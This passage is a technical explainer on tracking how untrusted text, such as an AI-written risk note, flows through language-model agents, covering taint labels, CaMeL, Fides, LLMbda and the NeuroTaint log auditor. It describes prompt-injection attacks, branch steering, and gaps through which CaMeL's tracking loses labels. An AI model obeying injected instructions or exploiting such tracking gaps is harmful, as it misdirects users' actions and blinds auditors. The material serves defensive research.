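A language model has no written branches for a compiler to read. Most current models are transformers, which pass information between positions in a text through a mechanism called attention. *Sightline* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains that the model weights the earlier tokens when it computes each new one, and that in practice every input receives at least a little weight. Any token in the context may therefore affect any token of the output. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) calls the movement of labels through a language model an open problem and concludes that, for now, one can only assume the output has the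 union of all the input labels.

Suppose the purchasing agent's context contains twenty items: its instructions, the bids, some delivery records and one AI-written risk note. Only the note has a label. The agent writes a refusal, a table of delivery dates and a reminder about a meeting, and the join rule gives all three the label {note}. The note stays in the context for the rest of the conversation, so a later answer about office opening hours gets the label too. If the agent saves the delivery table, the table carries the label into conversations where nobody has opened the note.

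The label can spread quickly once the agent saves its outputs. As a rough model, suppose that each task draws twenty items at random from a large database and that a fraction *f* of those items has the label. The output has the label unless all twenty items lack it, so

P(output has the label) = 1 − (1 − f)²⁰

If 1 per cent of the items have the label, 18 per cent of the outputs will. With 5 per cent of items labelled, the share of labelled outputs is 64 per cent, and with 10 per cent it is 88 per cent. Real agents don't retrieve documents at random, but each labelled output that goes back into the database still raises the labelled share *f* for the next task.

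*Over-tainting* occurs when so many values carry the label that it no longer distinguishes them. In a security system, over-tainting blocks harmless actions. In an investigation, it makes a forward search from the risk note return most of the database. Agent designs such as Fides, by Costa and colleagues, and CaMeL limit the spread of labels by keeping labelled text away from the model that plans the actions.

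Unlike Fenton's run-time tracker, the join rule cannot miss an implicit flow inside the model, because it labels the whole output of the call whether the model writes "accept" or "refuse". An implicit flow can still go untracked afterwards if ordinary code branches on the model's answer without a program-counter label.

How often the rule is wrong depends on how the inputs were chosen. Xu and colleagues examined model calls in open-source programs from 2,103 families of code repositories. In these programs, a developer writes a prompt with gaps, and the program fills each gap with an input such as a user's question or a document. The rule was wrong about the 12 to 14 per cent of these inputs that did not reach the output, meaning that the output neither reflected their content nor contained a decision based on it. It is probably wrong more often for an agent that searches a database, since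 a search can return many irrelevant documents.

### Keeping only the labels the answer needs

Siddiqui, Gaonkar and colleagues (2024), in *Permissive Information-Flow Analysis for Large Language Models*, propose a way to drop unnecessary labels. Suppose the manufacturer marks AI-written text as untrusted and audited accounts as trusted. The method then works as follows:

1. The model answers using all the documents, and the system records the answer, for example "refuse".
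2. The system removes the untrusted documents and measures how likely the model now is to give the same answer.
3. If the answer has become much less likely, the system keeps the label "untrusted". If the change is within a set tolerance, it chooses the label "trusted".
4. The model answers again using only the documents that the chosen label allows, and the system returns this second answer with that label.

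The final step provides the security. When the system returns a trusted answer, the model wrote that answer without the untrusted documents in its context, so an instruction hidden in the risk note cannot have changed the answer's wording. This holds even when the comparison in step 3 is wrong, which an attacker may be able to cause.

Siddiqui and colleagues tested the method on two sizes of Llama 2, an open model from 2023. In the first test, the model answered questions about invented personal records using 14 documents, each with its own label, which gives 16,384 possible sets. The method found exactly the right minimal sets for 86 per cent of the questions with both models. Asking the model which documents had mattered gave the right sets for only 2 per cent of questions with the smaller model and 13 per cent with the larger.

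The second test used pairs of news articles, one trusted and one not. Of 3,465 questions, 647 did not need the untrusted article, and the method detected this in 57 per cent of those cases with the smaller model and 39 per cent with the larger. Among the answers it marked as trusted, 23 per cent with the smaller model and 19 per cent with the larger did need the untrusted article, which the method had removed. In these cases the second answer is still free of untrusted text, but it may be worse.

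The third test was the most similar to the purchasing agent. It used 40 handwritten conversations in which an assistant searched the web, email or a calendar. A better label was possible in 20 of them, and the method found it in 17 with the smaller model and 19 with the larger. Asking the model worked better than in the first test, succeeding in 9 and 16 cases respectively.

These results are encouraging for simple labels, but the first two tests were easier than the task a working system faces, because they measured the likelihood of a correct answer supplied with the dataset. A working system has only the model's own answer, which may be wrong. The agent test used the model's own answers, but it was small, and its searches returned at most two documents.

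The method also gives up part of noninterference, because the system has to look at all the documents to choose the label. Suppose the manufacturer acts automatically on trusted answers and sends untrusted ones to an employee. If the risk note agrees with the accounts, the model rejects the bid with or without the note, and the rejection goes out automatically. If the note praises the supplier, the first answer may be "accept", which the accounts alone make unlikely. In that case the system keeps the label "untrusted", and an employee reviews the bid. So although the note doesn't affect the words of a trusted answer, its content determines whether a person sees the case. Denning described a similar problem in 1976, warning that a change of label can itself pass on information.

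Someone tracing the note could also misread a dropped label, which means only that the system could produce a suitable answer without the note. If a credit report contains the same warning, the method may drop the note's label even though the model relied on the note the first time. Siddiqui and colleagues point out that a trusted source can endorse an untrusted claim by repeating it. This is useful in a security system, but if an employee pastes the AI-written warning into a trusted memo, the method can mark the resulting decision as trusted, and the label won't show that the warning came from a model.

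The amount of computation depends on how many labels the system has to distinguish. With only "trusted" and "untrusted", the method needs a few extra model calls. It might have to examine up to 2²⁰ sets, or about a million, to follow each of twenty documents separately. Tracing needs labels this detailed, so the worst case matters more here than in many security applications.

Xu and colleagues' tool, Sightline, avoids the repeated calls. It runs the model once over a recorded prompt and answer, which takes 0.12 to 0.20 seconds, and measures the attention weights from the answer to each input. A high weight does not prove use, because an input can receive heavy attention without affecting the answer, so the tool learns from labelled examples which attention patterns indicate real use. It sets its threshold to miss no more than a chosen share of real flows on average. With that share set at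 1 per cent, it removed 44 to 66 per cent of the unnecessary labels, depending on the model.

Sightline also handled redundant documents well. Xu and colleagues score each method on how well it separates used from unused inputs, where guessing scores 50 and perfect separation scores 100. When the inputs contained duplicates, Sightline scored 99 to 100, while removing one input at a time scored 54 to 69.

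Unlike Siddiqui and colleagues' method, Sightline leaves the original answer in place, which makes it suitable for investigating past decisions. However, its guarantee is statistical and assumes that new calls resemble the ones used to set the threshold. A note written to escape detection would break that assumption.

### How much a yes or no can carry

The labels so far record only whether a flow may exist. *Quantitative information flow* measures the size of a flow as a reduction in uncertainty. *GIF* (2026), a method for estimating flows through language models, uses the same definition. The unit is the bit, the amount of information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely.

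A result with N possible values can carry at most log₂ N bits about the note. To see why, let H(result) be the uncertainty about the result before anyone sees the note, and H(result | note) the uncertainty that remains afterwards. The flow is the difference:

flow = H(result) − H(result | note) ≤ H(result) ≤ log₂ N

The first inequality holds because the remaining uncertainty cannot be negative. The second holds because uncertainty is at most log₂ N, which it reaches when all N values are equally likely. A choice among eight bidders can therefore carry at most 3 bits, and a yes-or-no decision at most 1. A letter of 200 tokens, each from a vocabulary of 100,000, could carry up to about 3,300 bits.

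The actual information flow is often below the limit. For example, if the note is present half the time and the refusal rates are the invented ones used earlier (90 per cent with the note, 20 per cent without), learning whether the note is present removes about 0.4 bits of uncertainty about the decision.

A low limit on information flow helps protect confidentiality. A single yes-or-no answer cannot reveal a sixteen-digit card number, which takes about 53 bits, although the answers to 54 well-chosen questions could. But the same limit does not rule out strong influence. The contract decision is one bit, so a note can control it completely by passing on only that bit. A covering letter might copy several sentences from the note, and so carry hundreds of bits, without changing anything. An auditor who ignored every flow below 10 bits would ignore every yes-or-no decision the agent made.

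The limit is more useful for controlling what other information is passed along with a decision. Costa and colleagues add a value's type to its label, so a policy can treat a yes or no extracted from an untrusted document differently from free text. A yes or no cannot carry a hidden instruction to the next program, but it can still be wrong.

Estimating the flow through an actual model is harder than bounding it. GIF calculates how strongly small changes to an input would shift the model's output. Xu and colleagues show that this kind of signal almost disappears when the model is nearly certain of its answer. If the risk note made the agent certain that it should refuse, the estimate of the note's influence on that refusal can be close to zero.

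## Agents designed to keep untrusted data away from decisions

Under the join rule, everything a model writes after reading the risk note gets the note's label. Several agent designs limit this spread by controlling which model reads the note. They were designed to stop *prompt injection*, an attack in which someone hides instructions in a document or email and the agent obeys them as if they came from its user. To block these instructions, the agents have to track which data affects which action. An auditor can use the same records to trace the influence of AI outputs, although the agents were not designed for this and the risk note may contain an honest mistake rather than an attack.

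### One model plans and another reads

The basic design comes from the developer Simon Willison, whom the news site TechSpot credits with coining the term "prompt injection" in 2022. In *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, Willison (2023) considers an assistant that manages its user's email and receives a message telling it to delete everything.

His solution uses two models. A *privileged* model reads the user's request and decides which tools to call. Tools are functions such as searching a database or sending an email. A *quarantined* model reads the untrusted emails but has no tools. It stores its answer in a variable, which the privileged model handles by name without seeing the content. An email can still mislead the quarantined model, but its instructions don't reach the model that can delete things.

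This pattern protects the choice of actions better than it protects the data they use. Suppose the user asks the assistant to send Bob the document he requested in the last meeting. The privileged model correctly plans to find the meeting notes, extract Bob's address and send the document. If someone has tampered with the notes, the quarantined model may extract the wrong address, and the assistant will send the document to the wrong person. Willison later acknowledged a flaw in his pattern and welcomed CaMeL, a Google DeepMind system, partly because it addressed the problem.

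### CaMeL: the contract decision as a program

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, keeps the two models and adds data tracking. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) explains how it works. The privileged model turns the user's request into a short program in a restricted version of Python. An interpreter runs the program, makes the tool calls and treats the quarantined model as one more function. It labels each value with *Sources*, which record where the value came from, and *Readers*, which record who may see it. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a small function that examines the call and its arguments and returns "allow" or "deny" with a reason.

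Suppose a purchasing manager types, "Check our notes on supplier 17 and send the standard refusal if they rate it as high risk." The privileged model might write this program, here with the information the interpreter would attach:

| Step | Sources | Readers |
|---|---|---|
| bid := get_bid(17) | supplier 17 | purchasing staff, supplier 17 |
| note := get_note(17) | assessment model | purchasing staff |
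| risky := quarantined model's yes or no to "Does this note rate the supplier as high risk?" | assessment model, quarantined model | purchasing staff |
| if risky then send_letter(bid.contact, standard refusal) | address: supplier 17; wording: company template; condition: same as *risky* | condition: purchasing staff |

None of the letter's words come from the note, so this is an implicit flow, but CaMeL still records it. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) explain in *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow* that a tool call inside an "if" carries the label of the condition, and that CaMeL blocks a message if sending it would reveal a secret condition. Here, supplier 17 would learn something from the refusal about a note that only purchasing staff may read, so the manufacturer would have to write a policy that permits the message.

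An auditor who starts from the letter can follow the record back to the condition, the quarantined model's answer, the note and the assessment model. The bid's price is not in the record because the program never used it. If one model had read everything in a single context, the record would have to list the price, the delivery records and whatever else the agent had retrieved.

The program also reduces the work needed for the counterfactual test. The privileged model wrote it before any model in the agent had read the note, so the note cannot have changed the program. After that, the agent uses a model only for the yes-or-no answer, and ordinary code does the rest. The auditor can therefore repeat one short question instead of the whole purchase. If the quarantined model answers "yes" in 98 of 100 trials with the note and in 3 of 100 with a neutral one (invented figures), the note raised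 the chance of refusal by 95 percentage points. This calculation assumes that the first version of the program ran without errors. If it failed, CaMeL may have had the privileged model write a new version after seeing an error message, which the note could have affected.

### Fides: hiding the note from the planner

In Fides, by Costa and colleagues, the planning model chooses one step at a time, so it can react to what it finds. Each round works as follows:

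1. The planning model reads the conversation so far and proposes a tool call or a final answer.
2. A policy engine checks the labels of the proposed call and its arguments, and stops the call if they break a rule.
3. The tool runs. Its result gets the join of the labels of the call, the arguments and any data the tool read.
4. If showing the result to the planner would raise the conversation's label, Fides stores it in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name. Otherwise, the planner sees the result.

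Without step 4, one untrusted document would cause the rest of the conversation to be labeled untrusted. Fides hides only the fields that need hiding, so the planner might see the amount and date of a bank transfer but not the message attached to it.

The planner can still use a hidden value by passing its variable to a tool. In an example from Costa and colleagues, a user asks the agent to forward three emails as a Slack message. The planner chooses the tool and the recipient, and the emails' text goes into the message without the planner reading it. A policy can then require a trusted recipient while allowing untrusted text in the message.

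This is not enough for the contract decision, because the planner has to learn something about the note. Fides lets the planner ask an isolated model a question and restrict the form of the answer. The planner asks whether the note rates the supplier as high risk, allows only "yes" or "no", and then opens the variable that holds the answer. From then on, the conversation's label shows that it contains an untrusted yes or no, which the manufacturer's policy can accept as grounds for a refusal.

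A log of this run would show the single word that the planner received from the note. The auditor could change that word to "no" and rerun the planner from there. Later actions in the same conversation would also get the label, even those unrelated to the supplier. Costa and colleagues left restricted answers out of the version they tested, so their results do not show how well Fides handles such decisions.

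### Which audit questions the records answer

If the manufacturer keeps the plan, the labels and the values from each run, an auditor can get these answers:

| Question | Answer from the record |
|---|---|
| Which items could have affected the refusal? | A list, usually shorter than everything the agent retrieved |
| Did the planning model read the note's wording? | Yes or no |
| Did the note change the decision? | Unknown without reruns, but the auditor may need to repeat only one step |
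| Did an AI system write the note? | Known only if the tool that fetched the note attached its author |
| Is the note accurate? | No answer |
| Where else did the note go? | Only its uses by agents that keep such records |

In a test by Costa and colleagues, a user asked the agent to change a bank password if it found a suspicious transaction. Fides showed the planner the amounts and dates but hid the subject lines. The planner considered one large payment suspicious and changed the password without opening any subject line. From the record, an auditor can conclude that the wording of those lines did not cause the change, although the agent had retrieved them. The record also shows that the planner had little evidence for its decision.

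Security and tracing have different needs on the fourth question. A security engineer might reasonably mark everything in the manufacturer's own database as trusted, since outsiders cannot write to it. The risk note would then pass every check, and its label might name only the database. To trace AI outputs, the manufacturer would have to record each note's author when the note is saved and have the tool return the author's name with the text.

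### Gaps in CaMeL's tracking

A missing label is evidence that the note had no influence only if the tracking never loses labels. Garby and colleagues looked for lost labels in CaMeL while designing LLMbda, a small agent programming language whose rules are exact enough for mathematical proof. They found three problems that matter for tracing.

The first is the skipped-branch weakness that Fenton found in run-time tracking. CaMeL raises a variable's label only if the program runs the assignment. Suppose the program sets *approved* to true and changes it to false only if the note is bad. An auditor could trace refusals to the note but could not trace awards to it, so a rival who lost to a supplier with a favourable note would find no record of the note's influence.

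Second, CaMeL's retry loop runs outside the interpreter that tracks the data. When a program fails, the privileged model writes another in response, but the new program starts without labels. CaMeL censors the error messages to reduce this flow of information, but the failure itself also carries information, which can add up to a lot over many attempts.

The third gap affects explicit flows. Garby and colleagues report that when a program inserts an untrusted value into a longer piece of text, CaMeL treats the result as trusted. For example, if the program adds a line from the note to "Our records show that...", the combined text may lose the line's untrusted label.

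LLMbda attaches a label to every value and to the conversation itself. If a program tries to change unlabelled data inside a branch that depends on labelled data, LLMbda stops the run, because the data would stay unlabelled in a run that skipped the branch. Garby and colleagues prove a form of noninterference for every LLMbda program that does not deliberately remove labels, including programs that a model writes during the run. Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, has verified the result.

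The theorem makes one allowance. Labelled data may affect whether a run finishes, because a blocked run produces no result. Suppose an agent runs many times with one version of the note and many times with another, and an auditor looks only at results without the note's label. If *h*₁ and *h*₂ are the shares of runs that do not finish, then

difference between the two sets of results ≤ (*h*₁ + *h*₂) / 2

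The difference here is half the sum of the gaps between each result's probability with the first note and its probability with the second. If 4 per cent of runs stop with the first note and 2 per cent with the second, the difference is at most 0.03. If every run finishes, the difference is zero, so the note cannot have influenced any result that lacks its label. The guarantee depends on someone labelling the note correctly at the start.

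LLMbda also has an explicit command for endorsement, which Garby and colleagues let their test agent, Randori, include in its plans. Randori writes and debugs each plan in a simulated environment before it sees any outside data, so an auditor can find every endorsement in the plan and know that no outside document prompted it.

### Checking the plan before it runs

A record of one run shows only the path that run took. CaMeLoT, by Nikolaou and colleagues, examines a CaMeL program before any tool runs. It converts the program into a set of states connected by possible next steps, and marks each state with facts such as which tool the program calls and whether an argument comes from an untrusted source. Software called a *model checker* then checks every path through these states for rule violations.

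For example, the manufacturer might require the agent to read the audited accounts before it refuses any supplier:

on every path: send_refusal is called ⇒ get_accounts was called earlier

If a path breaks the rule, the checker returns that path and the privileged model revises its program. CaMeL's own policies check one tool call at a time and have no natural way to express requirements about a whole run, such as "every open case must eventually reach a person".

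Nikolaou and colleagues could reproduce 22 of the 28 policies that CaMeL uses on a standard benchmark. The other six depend on facts unknown before the run, such as who can currently read a shared file. In a separate test with seven deliberately unsafe plans for a computer-security agent, CaMeLoT caught all seven and a simplified CaMeL caught one. The team chose rules that CaMeL cannot enforce, so the result shows a difference in scope and is little evidence of how often real plans are unsafe. The checker can also reject safe plans, because it treats a loop as able to run any number of times.

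### Agents that work through a screen

The designs so far rely on tools with clear names and arguments. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) applied the dual-model pattern to agents that look at a screen, click and type. Such an agent normally checks the screen before every action, which would expose the planner to any text on a web page.

Their planner instead writes the complete plan in advance, with branches for expected situations. During the run, a quarantined model answers questions about the screen, such as "Is a cookie banner visible?", and each answer selects a branch. The plans average about 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with 5 and 4 for CaMeL's plans on the office and banking tasks of AgentDojo, the benchmark most often used for these designs. On OSWorld, a set of realistic computer tasks, the agent kept up to 57 per cent of the strongest models' performance, and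 some smaller open models improved by up to 19 per cent.

The design by Foerster and colleagues guarantees what they call *control-flow integrity*, meaning that only the planner determines the possible actions and the conditions for each. It does not guarantee *data-flow security*, which would prevent untrusted content from manipulating the values passed to those actions or used in those conditions. A misleading image can therefore make the quarantined model give a false answer and send the agent down the wrong branch of a valid plan, which they call *branch steering*. An honest mistake on a web page could have the same effect.

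The record is also harder to interpret. A policy or an auditor can check what a call such as send_letter(supplier 17) means, but a click at a certain point on the screen might accept a bid or delete it, so the auditor also needs the screenshot. Foerster and colleagues left data policies out of their design for this reason.

### What the AgentDojo tests measured

AgentDojo has 97 user tasks in four simulated environments: an office workspace, travel booking, banking and Slack. Testers run the tasks normally to see how many the agent completes, and again with malicious instructions hidden in the data to see how many attacks succeed.

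Costa and colleagues tested Fides with GPT-4o, a model from 2024. Averaged over the four environments, an undefended agent completed 84 per cent of the tasks and Fides with its policies completed 50 per cent. An agent that enforced the policies without hiding any data completed 42 per cent. Against the undefended agent, 152 attacks succeeded. Hiding data without enforcing policies reduced this to 21, and no attacks succeeded against Fides with policies, after the team rejected three cases that AgentDojo had counted as successes. With o1, a stronger model that reasons at length before it answers, Fides completed 68 per cent of the travel tasks, compared with 41 per cent with GPT-4o.

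*Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) cites a completion rate of 67 per cent reported by CaMeL's developers. Later tests by other groups produced lower figures. *Kairos* (2026) and *SecureClaw* (2026), which describe other defences for agents, include runs of CaMeL for comparison.

| System and tasks | Tested by | Tasks completed without policies | Tasks completed with policies | Successful attacks with policies |
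|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fides, all | Costa and colleagues | 84% (undefended agent) | 50% | 0 |
| CaMeL, all | *Kairos* | 87% (undefended agent) | 40% | 0.4% |
| CaMeL, all | *SecureClaw* | – | 30% | 0 of 629 |
| CaMeL, all | Nikolaou and colleagues | – | 51% | – |
| CaMeL, banking | Garby and colleagues | 67–71% (CaMeL itself) | 37.5% | 0 |

The results for CaMeL come from different models and setups, so the differences between them can't be attributed to a single cause. One likely factor is how well the testers described the tools. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends CaMeL to groups of agents, points out that the planner must write code to process a tool's output before seeing any. Performance was reasonable only after the testers added a full description of each tool's output format.

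CaMeL also uses more computation. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports that it used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens as an undefended agent for the median task with GPT-4o. Fides adds a model call each time the planner queries the isolated model. The extra cost hardly matters for a contract worth €410,000, but it might for an agent that answers thousands of routine emails.

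Randori, the LLMbda agent, completed 75 per cent of the banking tasks with GPT-5.2 while enforcing its rules, twice the rate of CaMeL with policies. There are only 16 tasks, and the margin of error is about 19 percentage points. Part of the gain came from Randori's ability to endorse data. When Garby and colleagues removed that ability in a test with another model, Qwen3.7-plus, the rate fell from 75 to 62.5 per cent. Endorsing data removes labels that an investigator would want to keep, unless the agent records where data came from separately from whether it is trusted.

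None of these scores measures whether the dependency records are correct. AgentDojo measures whether the user and the attacker achieved their goals, and an agent can block every attack while losing labels elsewhere. Garby and colleagues estimate that 97 of the 144 combinations of task and attack in the banking set fail simply because the agent writes its plan before it reads the malicious text, so those cases hardly test the labels. Testing them would require runs in which the true influences are known, and a count of the missing and unnecessary links in the record.

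### When outside text is supposed to decide

Isolation works best when the user's request determines what the agent should do. Costa and colleagues call a task *data-dependent* if the right sequence of actions depends on what the agent finds. By their count, 5 per cent of AgentDojo's workspace tasks and 10 per cent of its travel tasks are data-dependent, compared with 44 per cent of its banking tasks and 43 per cent of its Slack tasks. In many of the banking tasks, the agent must read a file and follow its instructions, and Fides often blocks the resulting action, as its designers intended.

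*AgentDyn* (2026), a benchmark with more tasks that change as the agent works, found that GPT-4o completed far fewer tasks with any of the tested defences than without one. The drop is not specific to isolation, because the benchmark covers several kinds of defence. But it suggests that results on AgentDojo may be a poor guide to how agents that use isolation would handle less predictable work.

Rejecting a supplier because of a risk note is a data-dependent task. The manufacturer paid for the assessment to act on it, so a rule that kept the note away from the decision would defeat its purpose. The practical choice is how much of the note to show the planner. Reducing the note to a yes-or-no answer leaves a clear record but discards the reasons. If the planner reads the full text, it can weigh the loss of a customer against a low price, but the whole conversation then depends on the note.

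A plan can also keep the privileged model formally separated from untrusted data and still let that data determine what the agent does. In one of Garby and colleagues' tests, the task was to follow the instructions in a file. CaMeL's privileged model never read the file, but it wrote a loop with a branch for each available tool, and the file's contents determined which branches ran. An attack succeeded this way with the policies switched off. An auditor reading the plan would see that the privileged model had made almost none of the choices.

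An agent can still pass false data to the correct tool. Randori resisted all but 2 of 1,296 attacks, and both successful attacks involved a file containing payment instructions. The user had asked the agent to pay whatever the file specified, the attacker had replaced the contents, and the agent paid. The labels could be used to trace the payment details to the file, but not to detect that they were wrong. Similarly, if the risk note contains a false claim that the supplier has lost its largest customer, the agent will make a bad decision even though it calls the right tool, addresses the right supplier and records the decision accurately.

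### Policies and habitual approvals

Someone has to decide which labels the data starts with and what each tool may do with data carrying each label. Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if at least one AgentDojo attack used it. That gives an experiment a clear baseline, but a company can't derive its labels this way because it has no list of future attacks. Even ordinary facts, such as who may read an email, can be uncertain. Fides infers the permitted readers from the sender and recipients, but one of them may have forwarded the email.

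CaMeL needs a policy for each tool whose use has consequences. Tallam and Miller, who work for a security company, warn that an organisation with hundreds of tools may end up with duplicate and inconsistent rules that nobody reviews as a whole. That also makes old decisions harder to reconstruct. If the manufacturer changes its refusal policy in June, an auditor examining an April refusal needs the April version, so the log should store the policy's version with its verdict.

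CaMeL can also ask the user to confirm an action that its policies would otherwise block. This works only if the user reads the request. Tallam and Miller describe *prompt fatigue*, in which people who see too many warnings approve them by reflex. They suggest reserving confirmations for riskier actions. Reading a calendar would need no confirmation, moving a file might need a click, and a payment would need stronger approval. They do not test how people respond to this scheme in CaMeL.

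The same habit weakens the audit record. Suppose the purchasing manager approves thirty refusals in two minutes, including the one based on the risk note. The log shows that a person authorised each refusal. If the approval also counted as an endorsement, the agent may have treated the note as trusted from then on. An auditor can judge the approval better if the log also records what the manager saw on the screen, whether that included the note, and how many seconds the manager took to approve.

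## Reconstructing influence from agent logs

Suppose the manufacturer used an ordinary purchasing agent, with no taint labels and no separate model for reading documents. When the supplier complains, the auditor has only the log of the run, which contains the user's request, the documents the agent retrieved, its tool calls and perhaps the reasoning the model wrote before each step. The auditor has to work backwards from the refusal.

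*Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and Tang, 2026) describes NeuroTaint, a tool that automates this work. The user first lists which of the agent's tools are sources, such as a web search or a memory lookup, and which are sinks, such as sending an email. NeuroTaint then reports which sources influenced which sinks and by what path, but it does not block anything.

### Keeping labels in the agent's memory

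The agent refused the supplier four months after it saved the risk note, so the two events belong to different sessions with separate logs. NeuroTaint connects them through a provenance graph in which every tool call is a node:

1. When a source tool returns text, NeuroTaint gives the text a label that identifies the source.
2. When the agent saves text to memory, NeuroTaint stores the labels in the same memory entry. At the end of the session, it also saves the graph to disk.
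3. When the agent retrieves the entry in a later session, NeuroTaint restores the labels and reconnects the entry to its original source.
4. When the agent calls a sink, NeuroTaint collects every labelled source with a path to that call and tests each one for influence.

NeuroTaint reports a link only if one of the tests in step 4 succeeds. Retrieving the note in step 3 does not count as influence.

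Cai and colleagues call NeuroTaint an offline auditor, but only the tests can happen after the run. The first three steps need software attached to the agent before the run. If the manufacturer installs NeuroTaint after the complaint, the note's memory entry has no label. The auditor then needs another way to find the session that wrote the entry, perhaps by searching the old logs for the same text.

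### Four checks for copied content

NeuroTaint first looks for the source's content in the sink's arguments, which here include the text of the refusal letter. It runs up to four checks, starting with the one that takes the least computation, and stops when one succeeds.

| Check | Method | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Inserted identifier | Add a unique random code to the source text and look for the code in the letter | Someone must add the code before the agent reads the text, and the model may drop it |
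| Shared text | Find the longest sequence of text that the source and the letter have in common | Fails if the model rewrites everything |
| Embedding similarity | Turn each text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and compare the lists | One relevant sentence has little effect on the list for a long document |
| Chunked comparison | Split the source into groups of sentences and compare each group with the letter | A passage on the same topic can match by coincidence |

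NeuroTaint's second check divides the length of the shared sequence by the length of the shorter text and counts a result of 0.15 or more as a match. Suppose the letter is shorter than the note, at 40 words, and repeats the note's phrase "may run short of cash by spring". Those seven words alone give 7/40 = 0.175, which is a match.

If the letter instead mentions "expected liquidity problems", the shared text may be too short, but an embedding could still reveal the similarity. The threshold is usually 0.60, where 1 is the closest possible match. For text retrieved from memory it is 0.85, presumably because a memory search returns text on the right topic anyway.

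Of these checks, only the identifier can distinguish copying from coincidence. If the credit report contains the same warning, the letter will resemble both documents, whichever one the model used. NeuroTaint also skips its causal test once a content check succeeds, so it would report that the note influenced a letter that quotes it, even if the agent had already decided to refuse because of the price.

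### Replacing the note with neutral text

If the agent sends the company's standard refusal letter, the content checks should find nothing. NeuroTaint then copies the agent's history, replacing the note with a neutral placeholder such as "No relevant information found". A language model receives both versions and predicts whether the agent would still make the same tool call with the placeholder. If the prediction is no, NeuroTaint reports an implicit flow.

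This method predicts the result of a rerun without doing one. It needs one model call per source, whereas the comparison of refusal rates described earlier took 200 runs of the agent. It also works when the agent's original model is no longer available. But the judge has to predict how another model would behave, and it may identify a good reason for refusing instead of the actual cause. For example, it might label the words "high risk" decisive even though the agent would still have refused without them because of the price.

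The judge also reports its confidence as a number between 0 and 1. Cai and colleagues warn that this is not a calibrated probability, so answers with a stated confidence of 0.9 may be right much less than 90 per cent of the time. An auditor could check the judge's accuracy by rerunning the agent on a sample of cases. The paper includes no such check, so an auditor should treat the judge's answer as a reason to rerun the agent.

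### What TaintBench measured

Cai and colleagues knew of no benchmark that labelled this kind of influence, so they built TaintBench, which has 400 scenarios spread evenly over 20 open-source agent frameworks. In half of the scenarios, text from a source is supposed to influence a sink. The other half have no such influence, although many contain both a source and a sink. The team ran each scenario five times, using GPT-4.1 mini, a small model from 2025, as the agent's model, and took the majority verdict.

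NeuroTaint flagged 203 scenarios, 187 of them correctly, for a precision of 0.921. There were 200 real flows, so its recall was 0.935. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.928. Fides, the agent design that hides untrusted data from the planner, scored 0.522 when the team used it as a detector for comparison.

| Type of scenario | Scenarios | Flagged by NeuroTaint | Flagged by Fides |
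|---|---|---|---|
| *Influence intended* | | | |
| Copied text or identifier | 60 | 60 | 45 |
| Content spread over several fragments | 15 | 15 | 6 |
| Text rewritten over several steps | 42 | 35 | 31 |
| Content carried between sessions or agents | 30 | 28 | 5 |
| Implicit flow | 40 | 37 | 17 |
| Other | 13 | 12 | 4 |
| *No influence intended* | | | |
| Source and sink on the same topic | 14 | 14 | 9 |
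| Action explained by the model's general knowledge | 6 | 1 | 3 |
| Other | 180 | 1 | 94 |

The results for implicit flows and memory are the most relevant to the supplier, and both are high. The false alarms are a greater concern, because NeuroTaint wrongly flagged all 14 scenarios in which the action merely shared the source's topic. Such scenarios would arise constantly in a supplier database, where several documents discuss the same company.

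Influence may also be much rarer in practice than in TaintBench, where half the scenarios contain it. NeuroTaint wrongly flagged 8 per cent of the scenarios without influence. If the note affected 20 of 10,000 decisions, as in the earlier example, the same error rates would give about 19 correct flags and 800 false ones.

A second model can remove some false alarms. When Claude Opus 4.6 reviewed the flagged cases, it cleared all 16 false alarms, but also 8 of the 187 real flows. However, it was judging whether the action was unsafe, so it might also clear a refusal based on an honest but mistaken risk note.

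The audit took an average of 0.25 seconds per run, and the judge's queries averaged 457 tokens. A query that short can't contain a long history, so the judge would probably use more tokens on a real agent that works for hours.

### How far to trust the scores

NeuroTaint's large advantage over Fides appears only on the benchmark that its developers built. On InjecAgent and ToolEmu, two older tests, the tools' F1 scores were almost identical. Those tests label unsafe actions, not influence, so they don't show which tool traces influence better. Fides flagged nothing on four of the 20 frameworks, which accounts for 40 of its 92 misses. Those 40 misses may reflect a poor fit with the frameworks more than a flaw in its method.

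A more serious problem is that TaintBench's labels describe what each scenario was designed to do, not what happened in the run. Two of the developers checked the scenario templates and some representative runs, and finalized the labels before comparing the tools. But if the agent ignores the planted text, the label still records an influence. With Claude Opus 4.6 as the agent's model, NeuroTaint's recall fell to 0.547. Cai and colleagues explain that stronger models may stop an attack before it reaches the sink. If so, many of the apparent misses are correct, but the benchmark provides no way to identify them.

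The paper also gives a stricter similarity threshold of 0.95 for "safe-control policies". If this threshold applied to the scenarios without influence, it would have reduced false alarms in a way no auditor could copy, because an auditor doesn't know in advance which cases involve no influence.

Wang and colleagues list NeuroTaint among the work that had not been peer reviewed when they wrote their survey. They found that none of the benchmarks they catalogued tests the complete chain of provenance in an agent's run. The results so far show that automated reconstruction can find planted flows in short runs, but they don't show how often it would correctly explain a real decision.

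### Two documents, either of them enough

A credit report that repeats the note's warning can hide the note's influence from any test that removes one document at a time, even with a perfect judge. Reruns of the agent might give these results (invented figures):

| Documents present | Refusals in 100 runs |
|---|---|
| Note and credit report | 90 |
| Credit report only | 90 |
| Note only | 90 |
| Neither | 20 |

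Removing either document alone changes nothing, but removing both lowers the refusal rate by 70 percentage points.

NeuroTaint has this weakness because it replaces sources one at a time and reports the one with the highest score. If the agent instead refuses only when it sees both warnings, removing either document changes the decision, so NeuroTaint can report both.

The complete remedy is to test every combination of documents, of which there are 2ⁿ for *n* documents. At 100 runs per combination, twenty documents would require more than 100 million runs.

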